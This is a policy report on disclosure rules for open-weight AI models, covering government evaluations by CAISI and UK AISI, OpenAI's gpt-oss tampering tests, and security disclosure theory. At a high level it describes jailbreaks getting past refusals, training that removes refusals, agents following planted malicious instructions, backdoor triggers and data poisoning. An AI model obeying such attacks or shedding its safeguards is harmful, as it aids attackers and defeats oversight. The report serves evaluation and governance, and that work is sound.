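# Transparency of Open AI Models: Policy Options for Government Oversight and the Risk of Helping Attackers

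## Open models and the disclosure question

An open AI model is one that anyone can download, run on their own computers and modify. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China, Meta and Amazon in the United States and Mistral AI in France all release such models. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their strongest models closed, so customers send requests and receive answers over the internet but never hold a copy. Governments want to know how developers build and test open models, and what people do with them afterwards. Some of what officials need to know could also help attackers find weaknesses to exploit. Disclosure means giving information about a model to the public, a government or a chosen group. Anyone who wants more disclosure has to decide what developers should reveal, to whom and when.

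### The parts of a model

The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. Anyone who has them and a large enough computer can run the model. The training data is everything the model learned from, which includes a vast body of text at first and then smaller collections of worked examples, human judgments of better and worse answers, and practice tasks. The training pipeline is the code, settings and procedures the developer uses to filter the data and to train and test the model. Documentation is the developer's written account of all this, and can be anything from a blog post to a long technical report. A developer can document its training data without releasing any of it.

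What counts as open is loosely defined. In *Can Open Be Too Open?*, Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) count training data as open if the developer publishes a large portion of it. They also accept a list of web addresses from which an outsider could rebuild most of the data, but they call this a weaker form of release because pages change and disappear. They found no agreement about what an open pipeline must include. Some developers publish training logs and snapshots of the partly trained model along with the code, and others do not. An open-weight model has published weights, whatever else its developer publishes. A fully open model comes with its weights, all or most of its training data, and its pipeline.

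Zingg and colleagues sorted well-known models by their status in October 2026 and found examples of nearly every combination:

| Weights | Training data | Pipeline | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Closed | Closed | OpenAI's GPT-5 family, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini 3 |
| Open | Closed | Closed | Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek V4, Google's Gemma 4, Mistral Large 3 |
| Open | Open | Closed | Zyphra's Zamba2 |
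| Open | Closed | Open | ALIA (Spain) |
| Open | Open | Open | Ai2's OLMo, Apertus 1.5 (Switzerland), Nvidia's Nemotron 3 |

Even the last row needs a caveat, because Nvidia withholds some Nemotron 3 data that it lacks the rights to redistribute. Marketing language adds to the confusion. Amazon (2026) introduced its Ergo model on December 1 as a "fully open-weights model". The phrase covers only the weights, but an official could misread it as "fully open" and expect the training data and pipeline too.

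The Chinese company Moonshot AI put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the training only in general terms, as more training on top of an earlier model, Kimi K3, across "hundreds of downstream domains". Moonshot also said it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data before the open release, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of tasks, the released model 81%, and the older K3 33.3%.

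Anyone can test the released model, but outsiders cannot check the comparison without the removed material and the uncut version. A summary of the results could also emphasize either that the cuts lowered the model's score by 9.5 points or that the model Moonshot released still solved more than twice as many of these tasks as its predecessor.

### Publishing a model and informing a government

"Transparency" can mean either publishing a model or informing a government about it. Publication reaches everyone at once, and the developer cannot choose who sees the model. A report to a government goes to a chosen recipient, can arrive before release, and can include information too sensitive to publish.

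A company can publish its model's weights without telling officials anything about the training data, or let government testers examine a closed model for weeks without publishing anything. A government can therefore seek more information without asking developers to publish more, and publishing weights does not by itself answer officials' questions. Government laboratories can learn a good deal by testing downloaded weights, but they can learn little from a finished model about how its developer made it.

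### What changes once the weights are out

Nobody can recall released weights, because copies sit on machines that the developer does not control. Deleting the original from Hugging Face does not remove them. When a company finds a flaw in ordinary software, it sends out a patch, and every user who installs it is safer. But Zingg and colleagues point out that models have no established channel for patches, that people may run them offline, and that a fix may not suit a copy that its user has modified. A person who wants a model's help with a weapon also has no reason to install the update, and the victim may never have used the model. Zingg and colleagues conclude that a developer must test before release on the assumption that an adversary will tamper with the weights.

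Safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks, mostly fail once people can run and modify the model themselves. Some are filters around the model, which a person running it at home can leave out. Others are refusals trained into the weights, which further training can cheaply remove. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, noted in a 2024 overview of open models that customers can also remove safety features through the further-training services that some closed developers sell, but in that case the developer still controls the model. Data filtering, the removal of hazardous material before the model can learn it, is one of the few safeguards that Zingg and colleagues describe as holding up after release. That makes Moonshot's choice of this method reasonable, and the missing details about it more interesting to a regulator.

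The developer of an open model also cannot see who is using it, whereas a closed developer receives every request and can suspend an account. CSET called the license the primary means of discouraging misuse of open models, but some people will ignore it. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub show some of this activity, including many of the modified versions that users upload. Oversight of the rest depends on downstream users being candid about what they do, and malicious users will hide it.

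This makes timing especially important. An official who receives information after a model's release can still warn the people at risk or use it to shape the decision about the next model, but cannot change the copies already in circulation.

### The question as Washington asked it in 2024

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that gave the Commerce Department 270 days to report on models with widely available weights. While that work was under way, CSET wrote an overview that asked what might happen if the United States left open models unregulated. The answer depended on what a person valued most: research, national security, oversight, safety or the spread of power in the industry. These aims can conflict, and CSET asked whether the United States should promote transparency to improve oversight, "even though it may also help malicious actors find and exploit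 vulnerabilities".

CSET left the question open, saying the answer depended on how each party balanced its priorities. Its recommendations included light transparency requirements for organizations that open their models. These organizations would describe in general terms a model's design, the resources used to train it and its intended purpose. This partly answers the question, since such general information gives an attacker little. It is harder to decide whether they should also disclose the more specific details an overseer would want next.

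The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, prepared the report to the president. It invited comments in February 2024, received 332 and published its findings on July 30. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) uses marginal risk as its test throughout, meaning the harm that open weights add beyond what closed models and other existing technologies already make possible. ("Dual-use foundation model" was the executive order's term for large general-purpose models that could also do serious harm.) The chapter on options, *Policy Approaches*, considers three courses of action.

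The government could restrict the release of weights through bans, export controls, licenses or a requirement to widen access in stages. This might, for instance, keep models with dangerous biological knowledge from people who would misuse them. It would also hamper outside scrutiny and research. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) identifies more than 250 publications that used open models in ways that require the weights. Restrictions might also drive developers abroad, and the risks would persist if other countries did not do the same.

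Alternatively, the government could monitor open models by gathering information from developers, hosting platforms and auditors, testing the models continuously, and building the capacity to step in. Monitoring would give it more time and allow a narrower response. The drawbacks listed in the chapter are public spending, burdens on small companies, the need for secure storage, and the intrusiveness of compelled disclosure, which NTIA worried could expose proprietary information. The list does not include CSET's concern that the information might help attackers.

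Alternatively, the government could accept openness, or promote it with subsidies and purchasing rules. This would burden developers least and widen access for researchers and small firms, but it would leave the government less able to understand the risks as they developed, and promoting openness might make those risks worse.

NTIA chose monitoring because it found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. The first of its *Recommendations* to the government was to "Encourage, Standardize, and, if Appropriate, Compel Auditing and Transparency for Foundation Models". Officials were to keep indicators, thresholds and a set of possible responses for each risk. NTIA also wanted audits of closed models, because the capabilities of the best ones are a fair guide to what open models will later be able to do. It called the interval before open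 models catch up the "policymaking runway". Restrictions work best in that interval, since a capability may be impossible to remove from circulation once it appears in an open-weight model.

NTIA acknowledged that evidence strong enough to justify intervention under the scheme might turn up only after someone had built or released the dangerous model. In *Untangling AI Openness* (2026), the academics Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma call NTIA's policy document the most thorough on the subject, but object that it dealt almost entirely with the risks of releasing weights. They divide an AI system into eight components, among them data, source code, operating records and the people involved, each open to its own degree. They argue that calling a whole model open or closed makes prohibition look like the natural alternative to permission. NTIA had a decent reason to focus on weights, since releasing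 them gives strangers a working model. For a disclosure regime, though, the component-by-component view is more useful, because once the weights are public, everything left to decide concerns the other parts.

### Why the question is sharper in late 2026

Governments have little time to prepare before open-weight models match the capabilities of closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes the scores of leading open-weight models on a composite index and finds the day when a publicly available closed model first matched them. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the overall open-weight leader, was 93 days behind, and Amazon Ergo, the American leader, was 177 days behind. Other estimates are close. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, put the gap in cyber capabilities at four to seven months, as *US Leadership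 on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a similar figure from Mozilla. By comparison, NTIA's consultation took five months from the request for comments to the report.

Hedlin writes that the gap is narrowing, but Raschka's figures for the gap on the day of release do not clearly show this: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A model a few months behind the best can, however, plainly do more now than before. A single average also hides differences between abilities. In the comparison that Amazon published with Ergo, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one software engineering test, 77.9 to 75.2, but scored about half as high on a test of scientific work, 35.7 to 70.2. An official worried about one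 dangerous ability needs to know the gap for that ability.

The makers of these models have also changed. In 2024 CSET wrote that the open ecosystem lay mainly in the United States and allied countries, and that a few companies such as Meta, Mistral AI and Microsoft had built many of the popular models, which made oversight fairly feasible. By September 2026 most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese, and Hedlin names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. American or British officials can download any of them, but getting the developers to explain how they filtered the data is harder.

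The supply may also not continue. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that in a July speech Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, then for security and controllability. Beijing has not yet decided how to balance these goals. In the meantime, a disclosure duty that applies only to domestic developers would miss the strongest open models in use.

### The decisions, in order

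Designing a disclosure regime for these models involves several decisions. It helps to make them in this order, because earlier decisions limit later ones.

1. Find out what is missing. Officials should examine what the developer has already published, and ask only for what they cannot learn from it.
2. Weigh each missing item separately, for its value to the people who would fix or contain a problem and for its value to an attacker. A summary of safety tests and the exact workings of a data filter need not get the same answer.
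3. Choose the recipients and the timing. Anything that bears on whether to release a model has to arrive before the weights go out.
4. Decide whether to compel disclosure or to encourage it, bearing in mind which developers a national law can bind.
5. Set up a way to receive and act on reports of flaws when nobody can repair every copy.
6. Decide how far to follow copies, modified versions and users after release, and who should do the following.
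7. Work out how to check that what developers disclose is true, and what happens to a developer whose account turns out to be false.

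## What published weights tell a government, and what they leave out

When a company releases an open-weight model, officials will want to know what it can do and what it could do after someone tampers with it, for instance by training it further. They will also want to know what data the developer trained it on, what tests and safeguards it had before release, who uses it, and who is responsible if something goes wrong. Anyone who downloads the weights can answer some of these questions without the developer's help.

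| Question | Can the weights alone answer it? |
|---|---|
| What can the model do? | Largely, for the abilities that someone tests |
| What can it do after tampering? | Largely, if the testers pay to tamper with a copy |
| What did the developer train it on? | Hardly. Testers can only guess from what the model knows |
| What tests and safeguards did it have? | In part. Testers can see whether it refuses, but not what the developer tested or removed |
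| Who uses it? | No |
| Who answers for it? | No |

A tester might find that a model knows little virology, but the test results would not show whether the developer removed virology texts from the training data or never had many. As for the last two rows, the file does not show how many people run the model, and it does not have to name anyone responsible.

### Testing a downloaded model

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the part of the standards agency NIST that tests AI models. NIST now lists it as CAISSI. Since September 2025 it has published evaluations of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, a Beijing company known abroad as Z.ai.

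CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the procedure in the most detail. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, without sending any queries to Z.ai's online service. It used the settings Z.ai recommends and a compressed version of the weights that Z.ai appears to serve to customers. CAISI checked the setup by reproducing two scores Z.ai had published, then ran its own tests.

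Other laboratories can repeat a test run on a downloaded model because the copy stays the same, whereas a company can change a hosted model between tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of weaknesses in AI safety testing, recommends using fixed versions for this reason.

CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as capable in cyber tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In ExploitBench, one of the cyber tests, a model must build the most powerful attack it can from each of 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available marks, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected users. Z.ai had published no cyber results for GLM-5.2, so these tests gave a foreign government information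 that the developer had not reported.

Z.ai had not reported any results on safeguards either. CAISI first tried 30 plainly malicious requests, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. It still refused most when CAISI added publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. But on ten ExploitBench tasks that stated no malicious intent, the model never refused to build the attack. An official who saw only the first result would think the model much safer than it is.

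Outside testers can also find behavior that a developer is unlikely to advertise. In November 2025, CAISI asked Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking politically sensitive questions in four languages. In Chinese, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7% in English.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) describes CAISI's first evaluation of this kind, which covered three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted where they would encounter them. In the announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick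 said the report showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

That political framing is a reason to read comparisons between open and closed models carefully. In the GLM-5.2 safeguard tests, CAISI ran the closed American models with their developers' filters and the open-weight models without any. This fairly reflects what users get, since someone who runs GLM-5.2 at home gets no filters, but it is weaker evidence of whose model has the better safety training. For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models with the outer filters switched off. The public cannot get these versions, and a government needs the developer's cooperation to get them.

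Having a model's weights lets government testers run tests that the developer's hosting might prevent. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. In between, UK AISI and CAISI examined the model together without the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run. They had to estimate its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, so the estimate was less certain than for other models.

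Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and never achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker chooses on the target. The best closed models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. The same document scores GLM-5.2 at 24%, but CAISI's own report that month gave it 21.4%. A regulator should therefore not base a rule on differences of two or three points.

### How many months behind?

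CAISI calculates how far a model lags behind the best American ones with a method from school testing, item response theory, in which the models are the students and the tasks are the exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI then looks for the date when the best American models had reached the same ability as the model in question.

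In its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI reports these abilities on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro makes its odds about 14 times as high, so it should solve about 93% of the tasks on which DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5, and therefore eight months behind.

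DeepSeek's own published results suggested a gap of about two months. The difference comes largely from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a private test CAISI built in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing the results, so it did not choose them based on DeepSeek's scores.

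DeepSeek may have chosen to report tests on which its model scored well, or the training data may have contained material close to the public test questions. A government cannot tell which explanation is right from the scores alone, but it might be able to with access to the training data.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) tested only the cyber ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in two ways. In the first, the models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as one released five months before it.

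The second test was a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. UK AISI based its estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap on GLM-5.2's results in these two tests. It had previously estimated a gap of six to ten months from internal tests of open-weight models released from January to September 2025.

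DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse in the simulated network attack, where it fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that had not been among the best cyber models of its day. So it was five months behind on short cyber tasks, more than seven months behind in the simulated attack, and eight months behind on CAISI's broader set of tests. All three figures are correct, but someone who has to protect a hospital network should care most about the simulated attack, even though UK AISI calls it the weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

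The cost of an attack also matters, because a cheaper model lets an attacker try more often. An attacker with little money might reasonably prefer such a model even if it is weaker. UK AISI estimated that one full run on a simulated network, at advertised prices, cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Some limits of these tests make the models look more dangerous than they are. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the model starts the attack already inside. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten runs, which shows that it could attack a small, weakly defended network, but a well-run bank would be much harder to attack.

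On the other hand, UK AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. Only eight of the 70 short tasks were at expert level, the level officials most need to know about. UK AISI also warns that its estimate does not predict when open-weight models will match the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe (recounted in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). A backdoor, for example, makes a model misbehave only when it meets a hidden trigger, and a tester who does not know the trigger will probably never find it.

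All these results also come after release, unless the developer gives testers early access. CAISI dated its GLM-5.2 report July 8, and NIST published a summary on July 17, a month after the model became publicly available for download.

### What a model can do after tampering

CAISI did not test GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed. It described its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily the model can be misused, because they cover only misuse through prompts. UK AISI encountered so few refusals that removing them would hardly have changed its results. But tampering can also add abilities, and neither agency tried that on these models.

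Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested it by acting as a capable attacker would. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues object that developers usually report how often a model refuses unsafe requests, which describes only the model as released. For their test, they assumed an attacker who had technical skill, data on the dangerous subject and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

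The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, with little loss of ability on general tests. They then trained it further in biology, with access to a web browser, and separately in hacking contests. They compared it with three open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse.

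OpenAI's internal rules define a "High" level of biological capability, at which a model gives beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below that level. The tampered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of the company's four biology tests, but did worse on the other three and in cybersecurity. In tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with a browser. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available, without substantially advancing it. That conclusion was part of the reason OpenAI released the model.

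The comparison with other open-weight models was unfair to gpt-oss, because Wallace and colleagues tampered only with their own model. The others would probably have scored higher after the same treatment, which would make the marginal risk of gpt-oss smaller. That supports OpenAI's decision. But OpenAI judged its own product against its own threshold, and it tested a nearly final version instead of the one it released.

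The most useful finding for a disclosure regime is that reducing the amount of biology training data made little difference to gpt-oss's performance in biology. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biological material out of the model's early training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues tested the effect of the halving by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. The two did about equally well in biology.

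Other researchers have had more success with filtering training data. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite experiments in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about dangerous biology. They find the different results hard to explain because developers' documents often omit how much data they filtered or how much computing they used to do it. So even when a developer truthfully reports that it filtered its data, an official may be unable to tell whether this made the model safer.

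OpenAI's example also suggests how much a developer can safely publish. Wallace and colleagues described the kinds of training they used and the results, but withheld the detailed procedure and the tampered model. They judged that publishing this much would help other developers more than it would help attackers.

A government could run the same tests on any published weights, though imitating a well-funded attacker would be expensive. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes to save effort by sorting releases according to how they compare with the best closed models. Models that surpass the best closed ones would get the most intensive testing before release, an outside audit and continuous monitoring afterwards. Models that match them would get standard tests, and those well below would get lighter treatment.

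This is a sensible way to choose which models to test first, but relying on it to judge whether a model is safe is risky. In April 2026, Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, and an open-weight model that matches it will not become harmless just because closed models have improved. Setting a fixed danger level for each ability, as OpenAI does, avoids this problem.

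### What developers write down

Since weights leave so much out, an official has to turn to the developer's documentation. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for the most downloaded 2025 language model from each of the ten leading developers on Hugging Face. They added six image and video models, most chosen because people often use them for deepfakes. For each model, they recorded whether the developer mentioned each of five kinds of safeguard that matter especially for open weights.

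| Safeguard | Language models that mention it (of 10) | Image and video models that mention it (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing or filtering training data for safety | 6 | 2 |
| Training that makes the model harder to tamper with | 0 | 0 |
| Tests of what the model can do after tampering | 1 | 0 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 | 0 |
| Ways to identify the model and its copies | 0 | 0 |

Only gpt-oss has tampering tests. Even the first row is weaker than it looks, because Alibaba and Google gave the subject just one to three sentences each for Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Only IBM gave it a whole section. Some of the other developers were describing safety training done late in the process, after the model had absorbed most of its knowledge.

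Casper and colleagues recorded only whether a developer mentioned a safeguard, and at what length. They did not judge whether it worked, and they point out that a developer may use a safeguard without writing about it. They also left out the separate filter models that Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia publish for use alongside their main ones. The gaps in reporting could mean that developers skip these safeguards, that they use them without reporting it, or that good methods do not exist yet. An official would respond differently to each, so it would help a great deal if developers had to write "we did not do this" where that was the case.

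The table describes models from 2025 and earlier, and at least one developer has since disclosed more. Z.ai's GLM-4.5 had no mention in any of the five rows. In June 2026, Z.ai still reported no results on cyber ability or safeguards for GLM-5.2. In August, it warned that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai also published the model's scores on two cyber tests and that selected security partners evaluated it during the delay.

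That was a real improvement in disclosure, but the safeguards do not seem to have improved as much. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. They also report that the same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so they have an obvious interest in the result. But because the weights are public, anyone who doubts the figures can run a similar test, which is harder to do for claims about a closed model.

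Based on such cases, *EvalSafetyGap* recommends separate reports on access to a model, its measured behavior and the quality of its documentation. Otherwise a developer that publishes weights and little else can appear transparent. A model that anyone can test may also look worse than a closed one simply because more people have found its faults.

Good documentation can change how an official reads a test score. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on the fully open Swiss model, explains that the developers consulted three safety tests while adjusting the model, covering social bias, toxic language and hazardous knowledge. The developers held back the other safety tests until the end. Good scores on the first three should count for less because the developers could steer toward them, and nobody could have learned from the weights which tests they had consulted. The report also says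 that about 16,000 of the 3.7 million examples in one stage of training taught the model to refuse.

But even these developers did not publish the criteria for their manual tests of whether the model would help with weapons or child sexual abuse, because the criteria could help people with bad intentions. They ran these tests before releasing the model, and a bad result would have stopped the release. An official could still reasonably ask to see the criteria in private.

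Developers also often don't say what kind of attacker they had in mind. If they report that a model "resisted tampering", they could mean that it resisted a hobbyist for an afternoon or a government laboratory for a year. Zhang argues that this omission makes test results hard to interpret or compare, and proposes that developers state the attacker's skills, knowledge of the subject, organization, equipment, money and available time. Wallace and colleagues did state most of these details.

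Documentation gives the least information about who uses a model. For Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI resorted to download counts to gauge use. A month after release, the model had a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss. Such counts can suggest which models deserve attention first, but a single download may serve a whole company or never be used. Some developers know more because they also run their models as an online service and can see what customers of that service ask for.

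### What only the developer can supply

An official who has tested the weights and read the published documents will usually still need the following, and will then have to check that the answers are true:

- **Training data:** where it came from, what the developer removed, how much it removed, and any evidence that the removal changed what the model can do.
- **Unreleased versions:** how the model performed before data filtering or safety training, and how any deliberately tampered copies performed.
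- **Tests before release:** which ones the developer ran, including those with bad results, which ones it used to adjust the model, and what sort of attacker it assumed.
- **Safeguards:** what the developer built in, at which stage of training, and which possible safeguards it decided against.
- **Use and misuse:** what the developer has seen on its own online service.
- **Responsibility:** who approved the release, on what evidence, and whom to contact about a flaw.

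## When disclosure helps defenders more than attackers

Information that a developer gives officials about training data, tests and safeguards could also interest attackers. Computer security specialists have argued for decades about whether to publish this kind of information, and many favor publishing it. Their reasons depend on how people find and fix flaws in software, and some are weaker for open models.

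### The case for openness in software

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) gives the encryption method RSA as a modern example. The method is public, and each user keeps only a private key secret. Cryptographers trusted RSA because it had survived years of attack.

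Kerckhoffs's warning against relying on a secret that the enemy will probably learn does not imply that everyone should publish everything. His principle also assumes a secret key, and an open-weight model has no equivalent, because anyone who downloads it has what they need to run it and train away its refusals.

A second argument comes from open-source software, whose code anyone can read. In *Release Early, Release Often*, the programmer Eric Raymond describes how Linus Torvalds, while developing the Linux operating system around 1991, sometimes released more than one new version of its core in a day. Users who could read the code reported faults and suggested fixes. Raymond concluded that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that with enough people looking, someone soon notices each problem and someone sees how to fix it.

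Repairing a flaw in a language model tends to be harder than finding one, whereas Torvalds thought that finding the problem was the harder part in software. Zingg and colleagues write that finding a weakness in a model now depends mainly on how much computing power someone will use, while nobody has a cheap and reliable way to repair one. They also note that the "many eyes" argument is disputed even for software. One comparison found no significant difference between open and closed programs in the number or severity of their flaws.

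Ross Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, gives a reason to expect this. Opening a system helps attackers find flaws faster, but under ideal conditions it helps the people repairing it exactly as much. After t hours of testing and repair, the chance that the next test exposes a flaw is roughly K/t, where K depends on how good the code was to begin with. Suppose that hiding the code makes every flaw λ times harder to find. Then t hours of testing remove only as many flaws as t/λ hours would have removed with the code open, so more flaws remain. But an attacker also needs λ times as long to find each one, and the two effects cancel:

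(1/λ) × K/(t/λ) = K/t

If λ is 5, for example, both the tester and the attacker need almost an hour to find a flaw that would have taken ten minutes.

The theorem holds only if a system has many independent flaws, people find them at random, and someone fixes each one as soon as it is found. Anderson does not think real systems meet these conditions, and he uses the theorem to work out which departures from them matter. For instance, repairs are often slow. According to a study he cites, IBM fixed faults in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. Customers may also delay installing a patch in case it breaks something.

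Large numbers of obscure flaws also favor the attacker. Anderson imagines a system with a million flaws, each taking a billion hours to find on average. An attacker who needs only one will find one in about a thousand hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find about a thousand flaws, so has about one chance in a thousand of having fixed the one the attacker found.

Of these conditions, the repair condition fails most badly for open models. If nobody can fix the copies in circulation, testing no longer reduces the number of flaws in them, and λ does not cancel. Openness then simply lets attackers find each flaw λ times faster.

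### When secrecy works

Swire asked why programmers say there is "no security through obscurity" while soldiers say "loose lips sink ships". His example is a pit covered with leaves. It may well catch the first intruder, but it won't catch that person again or anyone they have warned. Secrecy is therefore a poor defense if attackers can easily try again, learn from each attempt and share what they learn. Hackers can do all of this with software sold in millions of copies.

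Attackers can find weaknesses more easily in an open-weight model than in a closed one. Someone with a private copy can try as many prompts as their computer can handle, has no account that a provider could suspend, and can post the prompts that work online. Keeping quiet about weaknesses that people can find this way therefore protects very little.

Swire contrasts the pit with a hidden camera, which intruders may not discover however often they break in. Some facts about a model are similarly hard to discover. Prompting a model a million times won't show exactly how its developer filtered the training data. Someone who wants to plant poisoned data in the next model's training set also can't easily check whether it will get through the filter. Keeping the filter's workings secret can therefore give some protection even when the weights are public.

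In a later article, Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, sorts disclosures by how much they help each side:

| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Open source: publish | Public domain: publishing changes little |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Information sharing: a real trade-off | Military: keep secret |

Swire argues that advocates of open source assume three things: that attackers learn little from disclosure, that it leads to better defenses, and that those defenses reach everyone who needs them. He thinks disclosure helps defenders most when a system has many outside users, nobody can inform only the friendly ones, and nobody can order them all to adopt a fix. Open models fit this description well, which seems to favor publication, but a warning helps those users only if they can act on it.

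Swire also expects monopolies and government agencies to keep more secret than is good for the public. Disclosure makes them answer for their work, which they may prefer to avoid. An official should therefore be a little suspicious when a developer says a detail is too dangerous to reveal, or when colleagues say the same about the agency's own findings.

### Why publishing AI research may be different

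In February 2019, OpenAI held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics used arguments from computer security, saying that attackers could build such a model themselves and that defenders needed one to study. Two master's students at Brown University made and published their own version to show that holding back GPT-2 was pointless.

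Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, object that the critics borrowed conclusions from software without checking that they held for AI. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because attackers might well have found the flaw anyway, and because a programmer can write a patch within weeks, which removes the flaw completely and reaches users over the internet.

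Disclosure helps defenders less when they cannot easily use the knowledge to protect themselves. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only simple and complete remedy was to give up master keys, and someone would have had to change the locks by hand in buildings all over the world. A blueprint for a uranium centrifuge is a more extreme case, since it helps a country build a bomb but does not help anyone defend against one.

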